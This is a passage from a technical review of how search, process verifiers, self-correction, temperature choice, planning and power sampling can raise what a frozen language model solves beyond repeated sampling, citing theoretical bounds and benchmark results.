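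min(C*, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)).

The proof uses a hard instance with a single prompt. The base model almost always gives a null response, which earns no reward. With small probability, it gives the only response that earns a reward. All other responses have probability zero. The rewarded response is chosen at random from the Y − 1 candidates, and its features are a random direction θ*. Every other response has features of zero.

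If β = 0.05, d = 8,000, C* = 10,000 and there are a billion possible responses, the hidden response has a probability of 1 in 10,000. An algorithm can look for it in three ways.

- It can submit guesses to the reward oracle, which takes at least 125 million of them by the theorem's count.
- It can draw from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about 10,000 samples.
- It can try to reweight the model. The right θ would multiply the hidden response's weight by e^20, or nearly 500 million, and expose it at once. But in 8,000 dimensions a random guess at θ is close enough to help much at most once in about 22,000 tries, and a null response gives no hint of a better direction.

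The minimum in the theorem is 10,000 here, so no method beats plain sampling by more than a constant factor. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes fairly close to the limit in general. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially in C, but the number of reward checks doesn't depend on C. With a poor base model, their method therefore needs more samples but not more checks, which helps when a check requires a slow experiment or a human expert's time.

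This worst-case result is the best theoretical support for premise 3. It shows that an algorithm with a guarantee for all problems of this kind needs about C samples on some of them, but not that any particular mathematics problem takes 1/p samples. In the hard instance, the wrong response contains no information about the right one, but in a real problem, a failed attempt may contain a useful lemma or an error that a second attempt can avoid.

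The construction also assumes premise 4. It uses a single prompt, so an algorithm cannot rephrase the question, add worked examples or ask for a plan first. The stronger oracle lets the algorithm reweight the model, which a user of a frozen model normally cannot do, but it allows reweighting only along the given features.

The theorem is a weak constraint when there are few possible answers. AIME allows only 1,000 answers, so if a response is just the final answer, the theorem requires only Y/8 = 125 reward checks. An algorithm can meet this requirement by trying numbers in order.

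The hard instance also becomes easy for a method that can read next-token probabilities. The null response and the hidden response are the only two token strings with non-zero probability, so at the first token where they differ, the model gives one option a probability of 0.9999 and the other 0.0001. Taking the unlikely option produces the hidden response in one pass instead of 10,000 samples. Foster and colleagues restricted their oracle partly to make the lower bound simpler to prove. They leave open what happens when the oracle also reveals the log-probability of each sampled response.

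They do show that a different kind of access can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, even if the reward oracle still scores only finished responses. If the algorithm can restart the model from any partial response, and the best policy is a token-by-token reweighting of the base model along known features, the number of samples depends on the largest ratio π*/π for a single token rather than for a whole response. For responses of H tokens, the single-token ratio can be at most 2 while the whole-response ratio is at least 2^H, which is more than a billion for 30 tokens.

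## Checking partial answers: proofs that repeated sampling can be exponentially wasteful

When a user samples whole answers, each rejection by the verifier rules out only one string, and the next sample can repeat the same early mistake. A process verifier checks unfinished answers, so when it rejects the first three steps of a solution, it rules out every answer that begins with them.

Suppose an answer has 20 steps with two options each, so there are about a million possible answers. Rejecting a finished answer rules out only that answer, but rejecting a wrong first step rules out half of them. Several recent theorems show that this difference can lead to an exponential gap between repeated sampling and other ways of using the same frozen model.

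### A row of twenty zeros

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give the simplest example. A model writes D digits, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only right answer is D zeros. The measure of efficiency is the expected number of calls to the model, each of which produces one digit.

With repeated sampling, each answer takes D calls and is right with probability 1/2^D. The first right answer therefore takes 2^D attempts on average, or D·2^D calls. A stepwise method draws one digit at a time, uses a perfect process verifier to check whether the partial answer can still lead to a right one, and redraws the digit if it can't. Each digit then takes two draws on average, so the whole answer takes 2D calls. For D = 20, repeated sampling takes about 21 million calls on average, and the stepwise method takes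 40.

Sixty calls are enough to sample three whole answers, and pass@3 is about three in a million. The stepwise method finishes within 60 calls more than 99% of the time.

The gap depends on how likely the model is to make a mistake somewhere in the answer. If an answer has D steps, each step is right with probability q, and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong, repeated sampling takes D/q^D draws and the stepwise method takes D/q.

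| Steps | Chance of a right step | Draws with repeated sampling | Draws with stepwise checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 21 million | 40 |
| 50 | 90% | 9,700 | 56 |
| 200 | 99% | 1,500 | 202 |

These results are consistent with the proof that pass@k is an upper bound for methods that only draw finished answers from one prompt. The stepwise method belongs to a larger class because it can also check partial answers and continue from the good ones.

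Botta and colleagues also construct a task on which every algorithm needs exponentially many calls. An answer is correct if it has an even number of ones and the model could have written it. The model picks the first D−1 binary digits at random, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, where it makes the number even. An algorithm can only try the 2^(D−1) possible sequences until it finds the secret one. The paper gives 2^(D−1) as the minimum expected number of calls, although an algorithm that never repeats a guess would need only about half as many. A process verifier that checked only for an even number of ones would not help, because every unfinished string can still become even. To be useful, it would also need information about which strings the model can write.

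Their other hardness result concerns the puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check a finished choice quickly, but the puzzle is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A perfect process verifier would have to tell, after each choice, whether the remaining numbers can still make up the total. If it could do this quickly, the stepwise method would solve the puzzle quickly, so a fast and perfect verifier is just as unlikely to exist.

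### When the verifier makes small errors

In practice, a process verifier is usually a trained network that scores partial answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies what happens when the scores are slightly wrong.

The ideal score is the value of the partial answer. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is the probability that the model will end with a right answer if it continues from that point. In the example with 20 zeros, a first digit of 0 has a value of 1/2^19 and a first digit of 1 has a value of zero. A stepwise sampler can use these values by choosing each next token with probability proportional to

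(the model's probability for the token) × (the value of the answer so far with that token added).

With exact values, the sampler produces only right answers, in the same proportions as the model would. But exact values are usually too hard to compute, so researchers let the model finish many partial answers, record how often it succeeds, and train a network to predict the results.

Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long answer. In one example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and an answer is right if it contains no *c*. If the verifier overrates by 10% every partial answer that ends in *a*, the sampler picks *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the sampler writes about 5,240 *a*'s, where a correct sampler would nearly always write between 4,850 and 5,150.

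All those strings are still correct, so this error would not reduce coverage. It matters to Rohatgi and colleagues because they want to produce correct answers in the right proportions, which is harder than finding one correct answer.

Their other example is more worrying for coverage. Its verifier lags one step behind, scoring each partial answer as it stood before the latest token. The scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they provide no guidance because every option for the next token gets the same score. On the row of 20 zeros, a verifier with this lag would accept a wrong digit and then reject everything after it. A sampler that couldn't go back would reach the right answer about once in a million tries. If it erased the last two digits after each rejection, it would need only about 60 calls.

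Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that backtracks at random as part of a random walk over the tree of partial answers. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it either erases the last token or adds a new one. The weight for erasing is the estimated value of the current partial answer. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer answer.

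Suppose the current partial answer has an estimated value of 0.2, and the model is equally likely to add either of two tokens. If the longer answers have values of 0.3 and 0.1, the weights for moving to them are 0.15 and 0.05. These add up to 0.2, which is also the weight for going back, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If both longer answers instead have a value of only 0.02, the first estimate was too high, and the walk goes back with probability 10/11.

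In the long run, the walk spends time at each finished answer in proportion to the model's probability for that answer times its final score. If the check on finished answers is exact, errors in the scores for partial answers affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions but not the proportions themselves. If every score is within a constant factor of the true value, an answer of H tokens takes on the order of H² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk often stops at an unfinished answer, so the user may have to repeat it about H times, for a total on the order of H³ steps. That is a lot of computation, about a billion steps for 1,000 tokens, but the computation needed to sample whole answers can grow exponentially with H.

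Accuracy within a constant factor is a demanding requirement. A dead end has a value of zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so the verifier must give every dead end a score of exactly zero. On a hard problem, it must also distinguish a value of one in a thousand from one in a million. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average over the target distribution. But they show that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the scores are only known to be within some fixed amount of the true values.

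### How accurate the scores have to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove limits on any sampler that uses a frozen model together with a reward model. After any partial answer, the sampler can draw a random next step from the frozen model, where a step can be a token or a whole sentence. It can also use the reward model to score any partial answer. It may submit an answer only if it has queried the frozen model at every point along the way, which rules out blind guesses.

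Two numbers describe the reward model. L is the largest factor by which a single step can change the score. The Bellman error, ε, measures how inconsistent the scores are from one step to the next. In a perfect reward model, the score of a partial answer equals the average score of its one-step continuations, weighted by the language model's probabilities. With a Bellman error of ε, these two values differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

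The sampler has to match a target distribution that favours highly scored answers, and no event's probability may be off by more than a third. If the sampler must do this for every reward model with a given L, then for answers of T steps its running time grows at least as fast as

L^(2T/3).

If the Bellman error is also at most ε, the bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With 300 steps, the bound is about 190 million when ε is 0.1 and about 2 when ε is 1/300.

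The proof puts most of the target's probability on outputs that start with a single opening out of exponentially many. The scores don't help identify that opening, so a sampler has to guess, and with Q queries it can try at most Q openings.

An error on the order of 1/T is also small enough for known methods to avoid the exponential cost. One of them, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a large population of partial answers. At each step it copies those with high scores, drops many of those with low scores, and extends each survivor. To get within a distance δ of the target, it is enough to keep

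L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

partial answers. When ε is 1/T, the factor that contains ε stays below e⁶, or about 403, however long the answer is. The total can still be enormous. With 100 steps, L = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 12 million partial answers, though fewer may be enough in practice. Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that builds one answer at a time and corrects its errors with an accept-or-reject rule, and its cost grows roughly as L·T³.

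Zhu and Lu's tolerance shrinks as the answer gets longer, while VGB can handle constant-factor errors, but the two papers measure error differently. Zhu and Lu measure it from one step to the next. If all the errors are in the same direction, they multiply to (1 + ε)^T over the whole answer. With ε = 1/T, that product is less than 2.72, which is a constant-factor error by the measure used for VGB.

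These bounds apply to coverage only indirectly. Matching a distribution is harder than finding one right answer, and a finite L rules out plain right-or-wrong scoring, because a score that drops to zero has changed by an infinite factor. But the hard cases in the lower bound amount to a search for hidden answers with high scores. They show that if partial scores are too inconsistent, having them does not keep the work required from growing exponentially.

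### Where the extra ability comes from

In the example with 20 zeros, the model contributes nothing. A user could replace it with a coin, or use the verifier to check a 0 at each position and write a 1 whenever the 0 was rejected. The second method would find the answer in at most 20 checks. Someone who thinks pass@k bounds what the model can do could fairly object that the example measures the verifier's ability and not the model's.

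The objection is correct for that example, and for any process verifier that relies on a stronger model or a human expert. The success is then due to the frozen model and the verifier together, and the frozen model might fail with a weaker verifier.

But sometimes the process verifier is just the final verifier run on a partial answer. A sentence that must not contain the letter e has failed as soon as an e appears, and the program that checks the finished sentence can also check the first half. Pass@k already requires the user to have this program. Lean can likewise reject an invalid step before the proof is finished, although it can't determine whether a valid step will help complete the proof.

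Values that come from the model's own attempts add no outside knowledge either, since they depend only on the model and the final check, but they can take a lot of computation to obtain. In the example with 20 zeros, a user estimating the value of the right first digit would need about half a million attempts to see one success, and that success would already be the answer. Training a verifier therefore saves computation only if what the verifier learns on problems the model often solves carries over to problems the model rarely solves. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training is accurate enough for their guarantees to apply.

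### A model that finds its own mistakes

If a model can find the errors in its own attempts, it doesn't need an outside process verifier. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a model that makes an attempt, labels a step as wrong, and tries again with all its earlier attempts still in the context. Like pass@k, the analysis assumes there is a way to tell when a finished attempt is wrong.

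The analysis rests on two main assumptions. The first, local support, is that after any correct partial solution, the model takes a correct next step with probability at least γ. The second is that when the model reflects on its failures, and the same first mistake has appeared in m failed attempts, it names that mistake with probability at least r. Otherwise it names a later wrong step, never a correct one. Each time the model names a step, its probability relative to the alternatives falls by a factor of e^η in later attempts.

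Theorem 4.3 covers a problem with one correct path of at most n steps and at most W options at each step. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, the model succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of attempts on the order of

n·W·m + (n·W/(r·η))·log(1/γ) + (1/r²)·log(1/δ).

This number is polynomial in n and W because a solution can leave the correct path in only a limited number of places. The number of independent samples needed can grow exponentially with n. For example, if a problem has 30 steps and ten equally likely options at each, only one of which is right, a single sample succeeds with probability 10^-30, but there are only 30 × 9 = 270 wrong turns off the correct path. A model that always found its first error and never repeated it would fail at most 270 times. If it found the first error only half the time, it would fail at most 540 times on average.

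The middle term also grows slowly as the model becomes less likely to take the right step, because γ appears only inside a logarithm. If γ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the middle term doubles, but getting past that step with independent samples would take a thousand times as many attempts.

Finding errors late in a solution is much less useful. Proposition 4.1 assumes that the model identifies only errors in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated all of them, and that every wrong partial solution in the first half can continue in at least two ways. For an n-step problem, the chance of taking a correct first step then stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about a million when n is 40. This happens because a wrong first step leads to at least that many late errors, and each failed attempt removes only one.

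Between these extremes, the amount of work depends on how soon the model detects an error. If it does so within Δ steps of the first error, and some further conditions hold, the main term in the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^Δ, where W is the number of options per step. With ten options per step, this factor is 111 for a delay of two steps and more than 111,000 for a delay of five. The bound still holds if the model wrongly flags a limited number of correct steps. Endorsing steps is riskier, because if the model endorses a wrong step and thereby makes it more likely, its chance of success falls.

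Wolf and colleagues thus have a reply to the objection about outside verifiers, because the same model generates the attempts and finds the errors, and the user needs only the final check that pass@k requires anyway. This reply works only if the model can detect an early mistake on a problem it almost never solves.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

A longer attempt can also beat many short ones without a separate check on partial answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task on graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The graph has two separate pieces. The model receives the lines, a starting point and two candidate points, and must decide which candidate is in the same piece as the starting point.

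Their main analysis assumes that each step in a chain of thought can look up the neighbours of one point. They defend this simplification by citing known limits on how many links a transformer can follow at once. If each piece is a single path of L lines, a chain with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing, and voting over any number of such chains doesn't help. With L − 1 lookups, a single chain can always find the answer.

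The short chains in that example stop before they could reach the other end, which may seem unfair. In a second type of graph, they have enough lookups to reach it. This graph has d stages in a row, and at each stage the model must choose between a route of length l and one of length 2l without knowing which is shorter. In this analysis, a chain can look up only points that it has already found.

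With 200 stages, the shortest path has length 200l. Their theorem then implies that a chain with 520l lookups can be right more than 99.9% of the time. With 210l lookups, the chance of a right answer exceeds one half by at most about 1 in 700,000. By a rough calculation, a majority vote would need tens of billions of these shorter chains to be right two-thirds of the time.

Another theorem by Mirtaheri and colleagues applies directly to transformers of limited depth and precision. It shows that one chain of polynomial length can solve the task, while a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than guessing. The proof assumes a conjecture in complexity theory that is widely believed but unproven.

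Both theorems compare a long chain with a vote, not with pass@k. The question has only two possible answers, so ten coin tosses would include the right one 99.9% of the time. Coverage becomes meaningful if the model must also write out a valid path. In one of the paper's experiments, a small transformer wrote out paths, and a verifier checked those from several attempts. Over part of the range, making the attempts slightly shorter meant that many more were needed to compensate. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, with majority voting.

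If the length limit is too short to write out any valid path, p is zero and more samples don't help. Pass@k at one length limit is therefore no ceiling for longer attempts, even if both use the same total number of tokens. (Longer chains do cost more per token, because a transformer's attention has to cover everything written so far, but that is a minor expense compared with billions of extra chains.)

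### How far the assumptions hold for real models

Several of these proofs treat an early mistake as fatal, but in ordinary written reasoning it usually isn't. A model that makes an error on line three can correct it on line ten and still reach the right answer. If only the final answer counts, almost any partial solution can still lead to a right one, so a perfect yes-or-no process verifier would accept nearly all of them. A value is more useful because it can fall after a mistake without reaching zero.

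Repeated sampling also looks better than it does in the theory when a model can recover from mistakes. If one wrong step spoils the answer, the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. A reasoning model can try an approach, reject it and start again within one sample, so its success rate need not fall that fast. Its pass@k then already includes part of the gain that Wolf and colleagues describe, so an outside search program can add less.

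The evidence that models can find their own first errors is encouraging but limited. Wolf and colleagues inserted a single error into chains of arithmetic and solutions to equations and asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct to find the earliest wrong step. It named the exact step in a meaningful share of cases, but sometimes named one much later. These tasks are simple and the errors were planted, whereas the theorem requires the model to find its own errors, most importantly on problems it can hardly solve.

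They also studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's attempts at AIME 2025 problems. About every 1,000 tokens, they restarted the model from the text so far and measured how often it reached the right answer. In successful attempts, this rate generally rose towards 100%. That is weak support for the theory, because the rate has to be high by the end of any successful attempt. The effects of individual self-corrections are more informative. Most changed the rate only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

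The theory assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already identified as wrong, but Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes go in loops and return to such steps. They consider this a major cause of failed attempts.

Trained process verifiers have worked in small experiments. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on bracket sequences, short Python tests and sentences without the letter e, using language models of up to half a billion parameters. On most measures, it matched the target distribution better than stepwise sampling without backtracking, but they acknowledge that the gains largely required extra computation. On an artificial task in which the verifier could judge some steps only after a delay, however, VGB found right answers in less time than stepwise sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the answer.

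## Drawing different samples from the same model: temperature, planning and likelihood

The stepwise methods need a way to judge unfinished answers. Without one, users can still change how they sample answers from the model, and this alone can help as much as drawing millions more samples.

Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and at each step the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.6. One wrong choice makes the answer wrong. Ordinary sampling makes all 30 right choices with probability 0.6^30, or about once in 4.5 million draws, so a million draws have a 20% chance of including a right answer. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest option and is equivalent to a temperature of zero, gets the answer right on the first attempt.

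Now suppose that at one of the 30 steps the right choice has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding always makes the wrong choice there, so it never succeeds. Ordinary sampling succeeds about once in 6.8 million draws. A temperature between zero and one can do far better than either. At 0.12, the model takes the likelier option at each step about 97% of the time. This gives it a reasonable chance of getting through the 29 easy steps and a small chance of making the right choice at the other one, so it succeeds about once in 80 draws.

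The best temperature depends on the problem. If three of the right choices are unlikely, the best temperature rises to about 0.18, where the model succeeds once in 17,000 draws. At a temperature of 0.12, it would need about four times as many draws.

All of these procedures use the same weights, and the ceiling for fixed sampling applies to each setting separately.

### Pooling samples from many temperatures

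If different problems suit different temperatures, it makes sense to try several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, did this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The five benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500, LiveCodeBench (recent programming contest problems) and Hi-ToM (questions about what characters in a story think other characters believe).

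Coverage was 7.3 points higher on average than with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, it rose from 60.0% to 73.3%.

This comparison gives the pooled method twelve times as many samples. The average share of unsolved problems fell from 41.3% to 34.0%. Taking twelve times as many samples at a single temperature would produce the same drop if the unsolved share followed a power law with an exponent of only 0.08. The largest gain, 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM, is the least convincing, because the questions are multiple-choice and a higher temperature produces more varied guesses. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

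In one control with a matched budget, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, all at a temperature of 0.7. The samples after the first 1,024 included correct final answers to some previously unsolved problems, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning against human solutions and rejected all of these answers as guesses. Coverage therefore stayed level, 6.67 points below that of the pooled samples.

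AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 6.67 points is two problems and the headline gain of 13.3 points is four. The other two problems apparently came from raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.7, which takes no extra samples.

Chance could also account for some of the differences between temperatures. Wu and colleagues describe a problem about counting the zeros of a function, which the model solved twice in 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. They take this as a sign that the problem suits the lower temperature. But if the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at every temperature, a batch of 1,024 samples would contain no correct solution about 13% of the time, and the chance of at least one such batch among 12 would be 82%. The sets of solved problems would therefore differ between temperatures even if temperature had no effect.

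The control with 13,312 samples is better evidence, since that many would almost always include a correct answer to a problem with a success rate of 2 in 1,024. They could easily include none if the rate were lower. If a problem had a success rate of 1 in 18,000 at every temperature, there would be a 22% chance that all 13,312 samples at 0.7 failed while at least one of the 11,000 or so at other temperatures succeeded. About ten problems remained unsolved at 0.7, so two such cases would not be surprising if several of the ten had success rates in that range. It would be hard to explain by chance a problem that the model solved 20 times at 1.1 and never in 13,312 tries at 0.7.

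The same paper compares Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never caught up with Polaris on AIME 2025. When Wu and colleagues pooled Qwen3-4B's answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it matched Polaris at 27 of the 30 problems. Here too, the pooled score appears to come from many more samples than Polaris had.

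### When several temperatures beat one

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared temperature schemes at equal numbers of samples. They tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on three benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. From these samples they estimated each problem's success rate at each temperature, so they could calculate the best mix of temperatures for any sample budget.

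If K₁ of the samples come from a temperature where the problem's success rate is p₁, K₂ from one where it is p₂, and so on, all of them fail with probability

(1 − p₁)^K₁ · (1 − p₂)^K₂ · …

The average of this quantity over the problems is a convex function of the sample counts, so a computer can find its minimum quickly.

As the temperature increased from zero, the success rate on nearly all problems followed one of two patterns. It either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Both versions of the 30-step example follow these patterns.

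The best mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% in relative terms for at least some budgets. But most of this advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues allowed the single temperature to change with the budget. An even split across all temperatures, which the Qwen3 experiments used, did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature.

The gain is small because splitting the samples between two temperatures leaves fewer at the one that works best for each problem. Suppose half of the problems have a success rate of 1% at a low temperature and practically zero at a high one, and the other half are the reverse. With 200 samples split evenly, each problem gets 100 useful attempts and the model solves 63% of the problems. If a temperature in the middle gives every problem a success rate of 0.6%, using it for all 200 samples solves 70%. If the middle temperature gives only 0.4%,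 it solves 55% and the split is better. In this simple case, splitting is better only if each problem's best success rate is more than twice its rate at the middle temperature.

Such wide gaps were uncommon among problems of similar difficulty. Difficulty matters because temperature makes little difference to a problem that is far too easy or far too hard for the budget. Orly and colleagues calculate that an extra sample helps most when a problem needs about as many samples as the budget allows, and that the benefit stays above 37% of this maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of difficulty. A single temperature therefore only has to suit the problems in that range, and the right temperature changes as the budget grows.

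Evaluators have good reason to tune the temperature for the value of k that matters, as Chen and colleagues did with Codex, because a tuned pass@k comes close to the best that any preset mix of temperatures can do. This is less certain for problems that a model solves less than once in 1,500 attempts, because the experiments could not measure their success rates well. The disputed AIME problems are probably of this kind.

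### Sampling plans before programs

Temperature changes individual word choices, but a model can word the same bad idea in many ways. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated samples for programming problems often differed only in minor details. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five sketches of a solution for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Programs written from the same sketch tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so success depended mostly on having the right idea.

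Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas:

1. The model lists a few observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. A program forms every combination of at most two observations and asks the model to derive new observations from each combination.
3. The program combines the new observations in the same way, and the model turns each combination into a plan in ordinary language.
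4. The model is told to suppose that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes an alternative.
5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations are false, but they lead the model to approaches it would rarely use unprompted.

On LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch raised the pass@200 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, from 55.6% with repeated sampling to 77.0%, a gain of 21.4 points. The paper's abstract compares the 77.0% with 60.6% for repeated sampling, which is GPT-4o's score.

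A simpler method, IdeaSearch, achieved about two-thirds of that gain, raising Sonnet's pass@200 to 70.2%. It prompts the model for one sketch and then, in a separate call, for a program that follows the sketch. Its attempts are independent, so IdeaSearch is a form of repeated sampling in which each sample takes two calls. The same model therefore has a pass@200 of 55.6% or 70.2%, depending on what counts as a sample.

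These comparisons match the number of attempts but not the compute. Across the paper's benchmarks, a PlanSearch attempt used 1,428 generated tokens on average and an ordinary one used 244. A user could draw about 1,170 ordinary samples with the tokens needed for 200 PlanSearch attempts.

Wang and colleagues also plotted their results against tokens, and PlanSearch solved more problems from about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven of its attempts or 41 ordinary ones. A rough calculation supports this result. At that ratio, 200 PlanSearch attempts use as many tokens as about 1,170 ordinary samples. Fitting the exponentiated power law to Sonnet's results at one sample and at 200 gives a coverage of about 60% at 1,170 samples, well short of PlanSearch's 77%. A fit to two points is poor, but the error would have to be large to close that gap. The token counts leave out the model's input,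 and PlanSearch includes the problem in many prompts.

Some users can generate many answers but have reason to submit only a few, as in a contest that penalises wrong entries. LiveCodeBench supplies a few public tests with each problem. Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed these tests and reached 77.1% with 20 submissions instead of 200, though the model still had to write the discarded programs.

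PlanSearch may help current models much less. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 90.8% with repeated sampling and 91.3% with PlanSearch. It had little room to improve. But it also works through a problem before writing code, as later reasoning models do, so it may already have considered several plans within each sample.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Greedy decoding finds the likeliest next token, but this does not always lead to the likeliest complete answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose a method called power sampling that favours answers with a high probability as a whole. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes the complete answer y, power sampling aims to produce y with probability proportional to

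p(y)^α,

where α is greater than 1. They mostly use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, so it gives a different result from power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the model starts an answer with *a* 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with *b* 60% of the time and then picks evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, the answer that starts with *a* has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the other three together have 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling chooses *a* 57% of the time. At a temperature of 1/2, the first token's weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for *a* and 0.6² = 0.36 for *b*, so the model chooses *a* only 31% of the time. Low temperature favours *b* because three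 answers start with it, even though each is less likely than the one that starts with *a*.

Nobody can sample from the sharpened distribution directly, because that would require adding up p(y)^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain, a process that makes repeated random changes to a draft:

1. Extend the draft by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1/α.
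2. Pick a random position anywhere in the draft and rewrite everything after it, at the same temperature.
3. Calculate r = [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)], where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new draft from the old one. Keep the rewrite if r is at least 1, and otherwise keep it with probability r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

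The q terms correct for some drafts being proposed more often than others. If these terms cancel, a rewrite that is half as probable as the old draft is accepted one time in 16. With enough repetitions, the drafts would follow the sharpened distribution exactly. The sum over all answers cancels in r, so it never has to be computed. The procedure uses the model's own probabilities and no verifier.

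On MATH500, power sampling raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, not far below the 78.5% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, it raised accuracy from 32.9% to 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the trained version, whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. Lowering the temperature to 1/4, which requires no Markov chain, produced much of this improvement, with 69.0% on MATH500 and 51.2% on HumanEval.

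Karan and Du estimate that a power sample on MATH500 takes 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. Later samplers for the same target are much faster. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, build many drafts in parallel. For two Qwen2.5 models on MATH500, this cuts latency from 18–28 times that of ordinary decoding to about 1.5 times. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite mainly where the model is uncertain and report speedups of up to 12.6 times.

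Sharpening helps only to the extent that right answers are more probable than wrong ones. In the 30-step example, the probabilities at each step do not depend on earlier choices, so power sampling with α = 4 is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/4. It raises the success rate from one in 4.5 million to about one in 220. Each right choice to which the model assigns a low probability reduces this advantage, and with nine or more such choices, power sampling succeeds less often than ordinary sampling.

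### Small gains on MATH-500 and none on AIME

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether power sampling could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on harder problems. They mainly used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained themselves. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised single-answer accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues first ran power sampling on MATH-500 with three base models, and it raised single-answer accuracy by between 2.35 and 3.5 points. This does not necessarily contradict the 25-point gain that Karan and Du reported, because the two papers use different baselines. Karan and Du compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at 0.6 with unlikely tokens cut off. Karan and Du's gain was only 5.8 points over low-temperature sampling.

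On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent improvement. The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

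Each row has 30 problems, so the smaller differences mean little, but the trained versions are ahead by about 6 to 14 points in every row.

Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a plausible risk of this method because a model that has started to repeat itself usually gives the next repetition a high probability.

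The test may be somewhat unfair to power sampling. Zhang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 in the original experiments, but kept the same 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. The chain therefore had the same number of rewrites for a text that could be much longer, and may have stopped further from its target distribution.

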